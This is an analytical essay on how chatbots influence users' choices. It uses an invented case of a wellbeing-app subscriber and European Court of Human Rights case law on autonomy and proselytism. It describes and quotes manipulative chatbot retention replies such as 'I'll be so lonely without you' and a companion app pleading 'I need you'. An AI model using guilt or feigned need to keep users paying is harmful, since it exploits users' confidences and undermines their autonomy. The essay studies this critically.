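# Chatbots and User Autonomy: Manipulation, Emotional Influence and the Limits of Legitimate Nudging

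## How chatbots come to influence users' choices

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, and also whether to leave a job or a partner. The answers can change what people do, which is often why they ask. But a chatbot's output can also read as affection, worry or hurt, and a user may act on it in ways she would object to if she saw how a company had shaped it. This concerns her personal autonomy, her capacity and freedom to run her life by her own choices. Philosophers and lawyers disagreed about where acceptable influence ends and manipulation begins long before chatbots existed, and they still do.

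### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

The probabilities depend on billions of numbers in the model, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a vast collection of books, web pages and conversations. The model can then continue a love letter as readily as a tax form, but it has no consistent manner. In post-training, developers adjust the numbers further, using sample conversations and judgements about which replies are better, some of them from users, until the model reliably answers as a helpful assistant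 would.

Researchers call the resulting character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping that character from the start of training, defines a persona as the hidden traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because her character and her situation together predict how she will write. The paper takes up the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many speakers in its training text, and that post-training then assembles the assistant from fragments of them. If that is right, some of the assistant's values come from those fragments, and they may include values that nobody at the company chose.

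The conversation itself also affects how a chatbot replies. *R²A* (2026), a paper on steering personas while a model is running, describes this in two steps. First, the task, the conversation so far and any description of the desired persona make some personas more probable than others. The selected persona then organises the whole reply. The user's way of writing is therefore one of the inputs. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes MIT research suggesting that users who see caring intentions in an AI system, or want to see them, tend to write in language that draws out caring replies. Someone who writes to her chatbot as she would to a friend will probably get friendlier answers, even though nobody at the company decided that she should.

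A company that builds a product on an existing model can shape the chatbot's behavior with a system prompt, which is cheaper than training. The software places these instructions before each conversation, and the user normally does not see them. The prompt might give the chatbot a name and a tone, and tell it to keep answers short or to mention the annual plan when someone asks about prices. With different prompts, one company can sell a brisk language tutor and another a doting virtual girlfriend, both built on the same model.

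The model behind a chatbot does not change between a user's conversations. To remember her, the product usually saves notes ("sleeps badly", "argued with her brother in May") and adds the relevant ones to the text from which the model produces its next reply. Everything around the conversation, such as the buttons, notifications and payment page, is ordinary software, which the company designs as it would any website.

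### Companions and general assistants

A companion chatbot is one that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, find that such products commonly express empathy, have human-like traits such as names and backstories, and adapt to the individual user, often with the help of memory. Replika advertises "the AI companion who cares", and its competitor Nomi promises a companion with a memory and a soul. Some companions imitate a real person, some have a fixed fictional character, and others, including Replika, let the user choose the traits. Replika reports more than 40 million users worldwide, according to Dear's *Cuddling up to the computer*.

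Companies sell general assistants such as ChatGPT for any task. Muldoon and Parke leave them out of their analysis because the firms behind them face different financial incentives. Goutbeek, writing for the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, counts them as companions whenever people use them for emotional interaction, arguing that many people who gradually came to rely on a chatbot as a friend or therapist first used it for work. Both choices are defensible. A definition based on what the company offers better reflects the company's aims, but it excludes most of the conversations in which people confide in a chatbot. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) asked Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes which chatbots they had used in the past six months. Of these, 83% named ChatGPT and 8% named Character.AI, a dedicated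 companion service.

### How many people use them, and for what

ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). More than 100 million of its users are in Europe, according to Goutbeek. In the United States, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the week before their May survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found lower use among 5,119 adults surveyed in February, with about half using chatbots at all and about a quarter using them daily. Three months of growth can hardly explain the whole gap, but some of it may be because one survey asked about language models and the other about chatbots.

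Estimates of emotional use vary even more, mostly because the definitions do. The strictest come from the same February survey. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 20% for medical advice. Age makes a large difference, as the headline of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates. The Imagining the Digital Future Center arrived at 27% of internet-using adults, but its definition takes in people who use AI to amuse themselves, and two thirds of the group do. The answers from inside that group are more telling than its size:

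- 38% ask for advice on personal matters such as relationships and life choices.
- 39% have told an AI system things they would not tell other people.
- 59% call it very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions.
- 35% say it agrees with them too much at times.

British figures are higher. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a third of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) puts the figure at 31% of regular users, using a category that covers talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. In the same survey, 38% said they trust language models for advice on personal relationships.

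In the message data behind United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. These figures don't justify the summary's claim that AI as therapist and companion is a myth. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is more than 47 million messages, and a share of messages is a poor measure of how many people confide in a chatbot or how much is at stake when they do. Someone who asks forty questions about spreadsheets and one about her marriage has confided in the chatbot, but only one of her 41 messages counts toward the 1.9%.

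A chatbot can affect a user's decisions without being a confidant. About 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* identifies decision support as a key way the product creates value.

Rainie and Anderson report that 22% of the language-model users they surveyed said they had felt manipulated. This figure is hard to interpret because people can feel manipulated by fair advice and can miss influence that works best unnoticed.

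### What conversation adds

Unlike an advertisement or a web page, a chatbot can respond to a user's objections as she raises them. If she says the price is too high, it can mention a discount, and if she says she is short of time, it can suggest a shorter session. It can also adapt its tone and vocabulary to her, based only on how she writes.

A chatbot with memory may also hold information that is more useful for influencing a user than an online shop's record of her clicks, such as her own account of why she does things, including what she feels guilty about and whom she misses. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that using systems that retain histories, preferences and disclosures feels more like a relationship, which fosters attachment.

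Chatbots write in the first person, which invites users to picture someone behind the text. Knowing that it comes from a program does not fully prevent this. Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person consciously believes. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' typed statements back into questions. It gave the first sign that people will confide in something they know is a program. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. Attachments to present-day chatbots can be much stronger. Scientific American reported that a man named Mike, who had created a companion called Anne in an app, said he felt he was losing the love of his life when the app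 shut down in 2023.

Until recently, users had to start the conversation, but general assistants are beginning to act unprompted. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) promotes assistants that learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask".

Good salesmen and good friends do most of these things too, but a chatbot lets a company do them with millions of people at once, at any hour and at little cost. The company can also change the approach for everyone by editing a system prompt. Users, however, can question a chatbot, ask for the case against its suggestion or tell it to drop the subject, none of which they can do with a billboard. The features that help a company wear down a user's objections also help an honest adviser answer them.

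### Mara's subscription

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Mara pays 15 euros a month for a wellbeing chatbot, a program that talks with her about her moods and offers exercises for stress and sleep. She knows that it is a program. One evening she writes that she may cancel, because she wants to save money and to see more of her sister. Depending on how the company has set things up, she might get any of five replies:

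- (A) "Your subscription costs 15 euros a month. If you cancel today, you can use the service until the end of the month." A working cancellation link follows.
- (B) "I'd advise you to stay. You have done the sleep exercises on most nights since March, and you told me that you sleep better."
- (C) A form on which "Pause my subscription" is already selected. To cancel, Mara has to change the selection herself.
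- (D) "I'll be so lonely without you."
- (E) "Don't cancel. I know what you need."

The same language model could produce all five replies. Reply B draws on memory, and reply C depends mainly on the design of the form. Replies D and E come from the persona, which the company may have shaped through training or with a line or two in the system prompt. Reply D resembles a real companion-app response to a user's goodbye, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025): "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

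Rational persuasion and coercion are comparatively easy to classify. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving her reasons and evidence she can assess. If Mara's sister went through a year of bank statements with her and pointed out that the subscription had cost 180 euros, Mara could check the sum, decide how much it mattered and still keep the chatbot. Coercion gets someone to act by using force or threats to make the alternatives unacceptable. If the company threatened to send her employer what she had confided to the chatbot unless she kept paying, the cancel button would still work, but she could hardly risk pressing it.

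The hard cases lie between giving someone an argument to examine and leaving her no acceptable way to refuse. Much everyday influence falls in this range, including a soothing voice, the order of the dishes on a menu, and the confidence with which someone gives advice.

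## Personal autonomy in the European Court of Human Rights' case law

Judges also have to decide when a choice made under someone else's influence is still a person's own. In Europe, some of these cases reach the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court), which applies the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention). Both belong to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Anyone who believes one of these countries has violated their Convention rights can apply to the Court, normally after trying the national courts.

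The word "autonomy" does not appear in the Convention. The Court derived the idea mainly from Article 8, which gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with that right only on a legal basis, for a listed aim such as protecting health or the rights of others, and as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". Several of the leading cases are about people who wanted to die or to refuse medical treatment. Their situations are very different from that of a chatbot subscriber, which limits what anyone can infer from these cases about chatbots.

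### Diane Pretty's case

Diane Pretty was 43 and had motor neurone disease, which had paralysed her from the neck down but left her mind intact. She feared the last stage of the illness and wanted to choose when to die. Suicide was not a crime in England, but helping someone commit suicide was, and she could no longer kill herself without help. Her lawyer asked the Director of Public Prosecutions to promise not to prosecute her husband if he helped her. The Director refused, the English courts upheld the refusal, and she took her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

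In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights first considered whether Diane Pretty's wish for her husband's help in ending her life concerned her private life. Paragraph 61 lists what earlier cases had counted as private life, including physical and psychological integrity, name, gender identification, sexual life, personal development and relationships with other people. The Court acknowledged that no earlier case had established a right to self-determination under Article 8, but it called personal autonomy "an important principle underlying the interpretation of its guarantees". Autonomy therefore entered the case law as a principle for interpreting Article 8, which is much narrower than a right to do whatever one chooses.

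In Pretty v. the United Kingdom, the British government argued that the right to private life cannot include a right to end that life. The judges answered in paragraph 62 that living as one chooses may include activities that seem physically or morally harmful to oneself. A state can still forbid such activities, but it has to justify the ban. People who want a companion chatbot that others think is bad for them can cite this passage. In paragraph 66, discussing a similar Canadian case, the judges used "personal autonomy" more narrowly, to mean the right to make choices about one's own body.

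The Court still ruled unanimously against Pretty. The judges were "not prepared to exclude" that the ban on assisted suicide interfered with her private life, but they found it justified. They found that the evidence did not support the government's claim that she herself was vulnerable. They upheld the ban because many terminally ill people are vulnerable and relaxing it might expose them to abuse, a risk that states are primarily responsible for assessing. The judges also noted that the law allowed leniency, since only one of 22 "mercy killing" cases between 1981 and 1992 had led to a murder conviction. The ban therefore applied to Pretty, who had full mental capacity, even though it was meant to protect people who might not be able to decide for themselves.

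In *(The right to) personal autonomy in the case law*, a study for a Dutch commission on the constitution, Koffeman (2010) traces how the Court went from calling personal autonomy a "notion" to calling it a "right". The Court first used "right" in *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2006), a dispute over frozen embryos. It cited *Pretty* as its authority, although the judges in that case had written only of a notion and a principle. It did not explain the change and continued to use all three words. The wording matters because a person can demand a remedy for the violation of a right, whereas a principle only helps judges decide how far some other right extends.

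### When a decision counts as free

Nobody had seriously suggested that anyone was pressuring Pretty to die. The Court had to say more about free decisions in Haas v. Switzerland. Haas had a serious bipolar disorder and wanted a lethal dose of sodium pentobarbital, for which Swiss law required a prescription based on a thorough psychiatric assessment. He wrote to 170 psychiatrists in the Basel region, and none agreed to help.

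In *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), the Court recognised a right to decide how and when one's life will end, provided the person is "capable of freely reaching a decision" and of acting on it. It also considered that Article 2 of the Convention, the right to life, obliges a state to prevent a suicide if the person has not decided freely and with full understanding of what is involved. A state that makes assisted suicide fairly easy to obtain therefore needs a procedure for checking that the decision meets this standard, and the Swiss prescription rule was one. The Court ruled against Haas. His letters to specialists had ruled out any therapy in advance, and the judges were not convinced that finding a willing specialist was impossible.

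The Court examined such a procedure again in *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), after doctors had ended the life of a woman who had suffered from depression for about forty years. According to its registry's *End-of-life situations* (2025), the Court accepted the Belgian safeguards that apply before euthanasia. It found a violation only in how Belgium handled the case after her death, because the review body lacked independence and the criminal investigation took too long.

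The Court explicitly addressed hidden pressure in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024). Karsai, a human rights lawyer, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Hungary punishes anyone who assists a suicide, even if the death takes place abroad. Both sides agreed that Karsai had full mental capacity and that his wish for help to die was genuine. But the government worried that other patients might come under "overt and covert pressure" to end their lives. Karsai questioned the evidence for this. The Court replied that a lack of data did not make the worry unfounded, and that it was for national authorities to assess it.

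The judges had also heard from two experts about how hard it is to establish that a patient's decision is genuine and free from external influence. A patient may ask to die because of a solvable problem, such as poor pain relief, and patients change their minds as an illness advances. Karsai lost by six votes to one, according to Health Law Blog Sweden (2024).

These cases support a claim about manipulation less strongly than they first appear to. The Court regards covert pressure as a danger, but in *Karsai* that danger helped a state justify restricting a choice. No applicant complained that the state had failed to act when someone pressured them.

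The applicant in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), a Jehovah's Witness, wanted to live, but in 2017 she had registered a document refusing blood transfusions in any circumstances, even if her life was in danger. A year later she had serious internal bleeding. Her local hospital proposed a transfusion, she signed a form refusing it, and an ambulance took her to a Madrid hospital known for treatment without blood. While she was on the way, doctors there faxed the duty judge, wrongly stating both that she had refused "all types of treatment" and that she had done so verbally. The judge authorised whatever treatment would save her life, and the surgeons gave her blood without telling her about the decision.

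The Grand Chamber, the Court's panel of 17 judges for its most important cases, unanimously found a violation and awarded the patient 12,000 euros. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. But the refusal has to be free, informed and unambiguous, and the law must protect the patient "against pressure and abuse". If doctors in an emergency still have reasonable doubts about the refusal after making reasonable efforts to resolve them, they may save her life without violating her autonomy. Spain lost because of flaws in how the decision was made. The judge had lacked essential information, and nobody had properly asked whether the patient could still decide for herself. The Grand Chamber added that her freedom to decide included the freedom to change her mind.

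Autonomy also extends to information about a person. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), two companies had published the taxable income of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper and through a text-message service. The Finnish authorities stopped them from publishing on that scale, and the companies complained that this violated their freedom of expression. The Grand Chamber rejected that complaint. It held that Article 8 gives people "a form of informational self-determination", which they can invoke when someone collects and spreads data about them in bulk, even if each item is harmless.

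Chatbot users may find it more practical to bring a claim about control over their data than one about pressure. Suppose Mara's chatbot tells her how lonely it will be without her because its saved notes show that she feels guilty about leaving people. The company's records could show whether it used those notes, but it would be much harder to prove that the message overrode her will.

### Three philosophical accounts of autonomy

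None of these judgments fully defines autonomy, and Koffeman explains why a full definition would be hard to write. If autonomy means living the life one wishes, it also covers living without torture, in liberty and with free speech, which other articles already protect. Philosophers have offered more exact accounts, but the case law matches each only in part.

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that want. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his craving and gives in against his will, while the other is content to be an addict. Gerald Dworkin developed the idea into a theory of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. Suppose a chatbot tells Mara "I'll be so lonely without you," and she keeps her subscription because she feels guilty. Her choice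 is autonomous if she is glad to be a person who never abandons anyone, but not if she would reject that guilt as a reason on reflection.

But months of affectionate messages may have produced the gladness too, so Dworkin also required that the reflection itself be free from manipulation. That seems right, but it means we cannot use his account to define manipulation.

The Court comes close to this way of thinking when it asks whether a wish is genuine or a refusal authentic, but it treats this mostly as a question of evidence. In *Pindo Mulla*, the doctors needed to know whether the patient had really refused blood, knew the consequences and still held to her decision. Whether she approved of her own motives was irrelevant. In *Haas*, the Swiss government went further by contrasting a wish to die that expresses an illness with one that is considered and lasting. The judges accepted the psychiatric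 assessment but did not turn that contrast into a general test.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He observed that manipulation distorts how a person arrives at her preferences without changing her options. This describes Mara's situation well, because the cancellation link still works and the only thing in doubt is how she came to ignore it. *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* (2021), a chapter on systems that detect and respond to feelings, adopts Raz's account because that account recognises that people need surroundings in which they can act autonomously.

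The Court's requirements that a patient be competent and protected from pressure correspond to two of Raz's conditions for autonomy. The Court has been much more reluctant to require the third, an adequate range of options. Karsai could have had palliative sedation, but he rejected it because it would take away what remained of his autonomy. The Court called this a legitimate personal choice but held that it did not oblige Hungary to provide an alternative. Nor has the Court said in these cases which kinds of pressure destroy independence. The standard cannot be freedom from all "external influence", since a doctor's honest advice is also an external influence.

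Other philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited *Relational Autonomy* (2000), doubt that people decide best when others leave them alone. People learn to run their own lives from parents, friends and teachers, and they can lose the ability in a relationship that isolates or belittles them. On this view, whether the chatbot has been making it easier or harder for Mara to see her sister matters more than how she felt on the evening she wanted to cancel. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) finds that the connection companion chatbots offer can help people develop an identity and a direction in life, but that chatbots can also undermine users' autonomy when their simulated empathy leads users to confide in them.

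In *Pretty*, the Court also included in private life the development of relationships with "other human beings and the outside world". When a relative's claims conflict with a patient's wishes, however, the Court has given weight to the patient. The mother in *Mortier* had not wanted her son involved in her euthanasia, and the Court found that the doctors had not violated his right to private and family life by leaving him out. The Court has not explained in these judgments what should happen when a person's closest relationship keeps her from choosing freely.

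### From the state to the company

The Convention binds states, so Mara cannot bring a case against the company before the Court. She would have to complain that her own country had failed to protect her from the company. Besides not violating people's rights itself, a state must actively protect them, sometimes against private parties. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation.

The classic case is *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A man had sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability in a private care home. Dutch law required the victim herself to file the complaint. She was unable to do so, and at her age her father could not do it for her, so nobody could prosecute the man. The Court held that respect for private life may require a state to regulate how individuals treat one another. It found that a claim for damages was not enough for a wrong this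 grave, and that the Netherlands should have had a criminal law that protected her.

*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) applied the same reasoning to the internet. In 1999 an unknown person placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It described his appearance, linked to a page with his photograph and presented him as seeking an intimate relationship with a boy his own age or older. He found out when a man wrote to him offering to meet. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had posted the advertisement because the law required confidentiality, and the Finnish courts had no power to order disclosure for this type of offence. According to Human Rights House, in *Violation of the right to respect for private and family life*, the judges found that the Finnish legislature should have reconciled the confidentiality of internet services with the protection of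 other people. A law allowing courts to order such disclosure came into force in 2004, too late to help the boy.

States can sometimes meet a positive obligation without passing a new law. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had monitored an engineer's messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using a work account privately. The Grand Chamber left states wide discretion over whether to pass specific legislation, but found a violation because the Romanian courts had not examined questions such as whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring beforehand, how far it went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. *AI and the Inner Sphere* (Soyol-Erdene, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, uses the case as a model for AI companies. A national court could similarly ask whether a chatbot company told users that its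 product would plead with them to stay, how often it does so, and whether a plain offer would have served the company's legitimate interests equally well.

The general test is whether the state has struck a fair balance between the competing interests. In *Karsai* the Court noted that similar principles apply whether someone complains that the state interfered or that it did too little. States have a margin of appreciation, a range of acceptable solutions within which the Court will not replace their judgement with its own. The margin is normally narrow when a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake. It is wider when the member states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it, especially on sensitive moral questions. A positive obligation must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

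For an ordinary subscription, the margin of appreciation would probably be wide. It might be narrower for a companion with which someone shares her sexual or emotional life. But in *Pretty* the Court refused to extend the strict approach from its cases on sexual life to assisted suicide, so an intimate subject alone may not be enough. A claimant could also point to the European Union's rules on manipulative AI as a sign of growing agreement, but they bind only 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states.

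### Freedom of expression on both sides

Any duty to restrain chatbots must be compatible with Article 10 of the Convention, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about receiving television signals from a Soviet satellite, the Court held that neither a company's legal form nor its commercial purpose deprived it of this protection. Article 10 also covers advertising, though states have more room to regulate commercial messages than political ones. Users are protected too, and a law that made chatbots cold or evasive, or discouraged frank advice, would affect people who want warmth or need such advice.

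*Lings v. Denmark* (2022) suggests that the Court might draw a line between providing general information about suicide and assisting it. Lings, a retired doctor who belonged to an association in favour of euthanasia, complained that his conviction for assisting suicides violated his freedom of expression. According to the summary in *Karsai*, the Danish courts had convicted him for specific acts of assistance. The Court therefore did not treat the case as one about information that others had a right to receive, and it found the conviction proportionate.

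A chatbot's message to one user about her own decision is more like advice to a particular person than like a pamphlet. The comparison has limits, because Denmark was enforcing a criminal law that protects life, and the Court gave it a wide margin on a moral question. Still, a rule against "I'll be so lonely without you" would be easier to defend than a rule against "you told me that you sleep better". The second sentence gives Mara a reason that she can check against her own experience, while the first relies on her concern for a feeling that the company has no evidence its product has. The Court did not decide in any of these judgments the prior question of whether a sentence that no human being wrote counts as anyone's expression.

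### The argument for a duty to protect users

None of the judgments discussed so far is about a chatbot or a manipulative interface. Someone who believes that states must protect users from manipulative chatbots has to build the argument from cases about other things. It would run roughly like this:

1. Article 8 protects a person's psychological integrity and her ability to run her life by her own choices.
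2. Article 8 can require a state to protect these interests against private companies.
3. Some emotional pressure by chatbots harms a user's psychological integrity, or her ability to choose, seriously enough to fall under Article 8. **(This is the weakest premise.)**
4. The state's existing law does not protect her adequately against that pressure.
5. A fair balance with the rights of companies and other users requires better protection, even after allowing for the state's margin of appreciation.
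6. The state therefore violates Article 8 if it leaves its law and practice as they are.

*Pretty* supports the first premise, and the Dutch, Finnish and Romanian cases support the premise about private companies. Whether existing law is adequate depends on the country. The boy in *K.U.* could show a specific gap because no court had the power to order disclosure. A user in a country with strong consumer law may find no such gap, or may find good law that nobody enforces. The premise about fair balance is uncertain because states have wide discretion, but the Court has an established method for testing it.

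The case law gives much less support to the premise about serious harm. The Court's strongest statements about free and informed decisions come from cases in which a mistake could be fatal. In *Haas*, the duty to check that a decision is free came from the right to life, but no life is at stake when Mara decides whether to pay for another month. The private wrongs in the other cases were also grave, or at least had a definite victim and consequence: a sexual assault, a child exposed to strangers looking for sex, a dismissal. The Court does not treat every unpleasant experience as a matter for Article 8. In *Denisov v. Ukraine* (2018), which concerned a judge's removal as president of his court, the Grand Chamber required serious effects on private life and found that the judge had not shown them.

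Emotional pressure by a chatbot is also hard to describe in the terms courts usually use. Soyol-Erdene argues that judges already have the tools they need, such as fair balance and positive obligations, but apply them mainly to visible and immediate violations, so they tend to miss slow changes in how someone thinks or whom she depends on. Teo and colleagues add that some vulnerabilities develop only during the relationship with the chatbot, so a law protecting fixed groups such as children will miss them. They call for a new theory of the harm that companion chatbots do. Because both works favour stronger protection, the gaps they identify are stronger evidence that the law has no settled description of this harm.

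The premise is much stronger when the stakes are higher. One lonely message on the evening when Mara wants to save 15 euros will almost certainly not engage Article 8. A companion that spent months persuading her to break off contact with her sister might, if she could prove that this happened and that it caused her serious psychological harm. Teo and colleagues also discuss suicides allegedly linked to chatbots. In such a case, besides relying on autonomy, a claimant could invoke the state's duty under Article 2 to protect vulnerable people, which the Court has extended to acts by which they endanger their own lives. She would still have to show what the authorities could reasonably have done.

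### The Council of Europe's declaration and AI treaty

The Council of Europe's member governments have addressed manipulation by computer more directly than the Court has in these cases. In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents them, adopted a non-binding declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. As *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* recounts, the ministers warned that machine learning tools can increasingly predict people's choices and also influence their emotions, thoughts and actions, sometimes subliminally. They suggested that manipulation may work below the level of awareness, exploit vulnerabilities or biases, or encroach on the independence and authenticity of a decision. The ideas of independence and authenticity are close to Raz's and Frankfurt's. The ministers called for public debate about where permissible persuasion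 ends and unacceptable manipulation begins, but did not draw that line themselves.

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in relation to activities within the life cycle of AI systems. On a natural reading, this covers the design of a chatbot as well as its use, but the article does not define manipulation or list forbidden techniques. Governments can also choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks through other appropriate measures.

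The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign the treaty. Once in force, it binds only those that have ratified it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A user such as Mara cannot bring a complaint under it to the Strasbourg Court.

It could still help her indirectly, because the Court reads the Convention in the light of other treaties a state has accepted. In *Pindo Mulla* it took account of the rules on consent to treatment in the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine, which Spain had ratified. A claimant against a state that had ratified the AI treaty could similarly argue that Article 7 shows what respect for private life now requires. Her difficulty would be that the article is so general. Karsai's case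 shows the problem, because the judges found nothing in the Oviedo Convention that recommended allowing assisted dying, let alone required it.

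## Persuasion and improper pressure in European religious freedom cases

The Court has come closest to distinguishing persuasion from manipulation in cases about religious conversion. Missionaries try to change a central part of people's lives, often in one-to-one conversations, and governments have prosecuted some missionaries for taking advantage of the people they approached. These cases fall under Article 9 of the Convention, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion. In the three judgments discussed here, the missionaries or their community brought the complaint, so the Court had to decide what a state may punish or ban. It did not decide when a state must protect the listener.

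### A conversation on Crete

Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman, became a Jehovah's Witness in 1936. Over the following decades the Greek authorities arrested him more than sixty times for proselytism, or trying to convert people. On 2 March 1986 he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki in the Cretan town of Sitia. They told her they brought good news, talked about the Swedish politician Olof Palme and about pacifism, and read to her from the Bible. By her account they stayed ten or fifteen minutes. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, called the police.

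Proselytism had been a crime in Greece since the dictatorship of the 1930s. The law covered any direct or indirect attempt to intrude on the beliefs of someone of a different faith in order to undermine those beliefs. The forbidden means included inducements, moral or material support, fraud, and taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". The quoted wording resembles the language on vulnerability in the European Union's AI Act.

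The appeal court in Crete acquitted Kokkinakis's wife but upheld his conviction. It held that he had analysed scripture so skilfully that Kyriakaki, who lacked a grounding in doctrine, could not challenge him. One appeal judge dissented because nothing showed that Kyriakaki, a cantor's wife, was particularly inexperienced or naïve. Kyriakaki testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs. She added that she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses.

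In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to three that the conviction violated Article 9. It held that religious freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change one's religion would mean little in practice. The Court distinguished bearing witness from "improper proselytism", relying on a 1956 report produced under the World Council of Churches. Improper proselytism can consist of offering material or social advantages to win new members or exerting "improper pressure on people in distress or in need", and can even involve violence or brainwashing. A state may punish it, but the Court declined to define it in the abstract.

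The conviction failed because the Greek courts had mostly repeated the words of the statute without explaining which improper means Kokkinakis used, and none of the facts they described supported their conclusion. So a speaker does not act improperly merely by being better informed and more articulate than the listener. The majority also did not object to the couple's silence about their affiliation, although it had gained them entry to the home.

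The three dissenters thought Greece was entitled to convict him. Judge Valticos compared Kokkinakis to an experienced commercial traveller beguiling a simple soul. Judges Foighel and Loizou argued more carefully that "teaching" a religion implies openness, and that someone who uses false pretexts or psychological techniques to dominate another person's mind is not teaching.

Two judges who had voted for Kokkinakis thought the majority had been too lenient towards the statute. Judge Pettiti objected to letting the state assess a person's weakness in order to punish whoever had spoken to her, though he accepted limits on coercion and "manipulative techniques". Judge Martens argued that a state which must stay neutral between religions has no standard for deciding which attempts at conversion are improper. He also doubted that anyone could say where insistent teaching turns into something like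 brainwashing. Martens had a point, because the majority had approved a criminal offence while refusing to define its key term.

### Officers, airmen and civilians

The Court applied the distinction again when three officers in the same Greek air force unit, all Pentecostal Christians, complained about their convictions under the same law. They had preached to lower-ranking airmen and to civilians. The military courts had turned their prison sentences into fines, which the officers would pay only if they reoffended within three years.

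One of the airmen, Antoniadis, served under the direct command of an officer who asked him after every leave whether he had visited the Pentecostal church. Antoniadis said he felt obliged to join in religious discussions because the officers were his superiors. Another airman, Kokkalis, was not under the direct command of any of the three officers, but one started theological discussions with him about thirty times and another about fifty, at first hiding that they were not Orthodox. Kokkalis described them as very good officers who were always polite, but said their approaches bothered him.

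In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights voted eight to one to accept the convictions concerning these two airmen. It found no evidence of threats or inducements, but reasoned that rank can make it hard for a subordinate to rebuff a superior or withdraw from a conversation, so an exchange that would be harmless between civilians may become harassment or an abuse of power. The judges added that this does not apply to every religious discussion between people of different rank. It mattered here that the officers had persisted and that both airmen had felt constrained, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied".

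The evidence about a third airman, Kafkas, was contradictory. He told the military appeal court that nobody had pressured him, and that he had started the discussions himself by asking one of the officers why he was so peaceful. He later converted. His father had told the lower court that the officers exploited their rank and promised his son leave if he visited their church. The military appeal judges upheld the convictions despite the son's testimony. The Court deferred to them by seven votes to two, reasoning that Kafkas "must have felt to a certain extent constrained".

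Judge van Dijk, who dissented on this point, thought that an officer should be able to rebut the assumption of undue influence, and that the alleged victim's own account should outweigh hearsay from his father. He suspected that the military judges had doubted Kafkas because he had converted. His objection is persuasive, because if judges discount a convert's denial on the ground that he converted, it is hard to see what evidence could clear the person who persuaded him.

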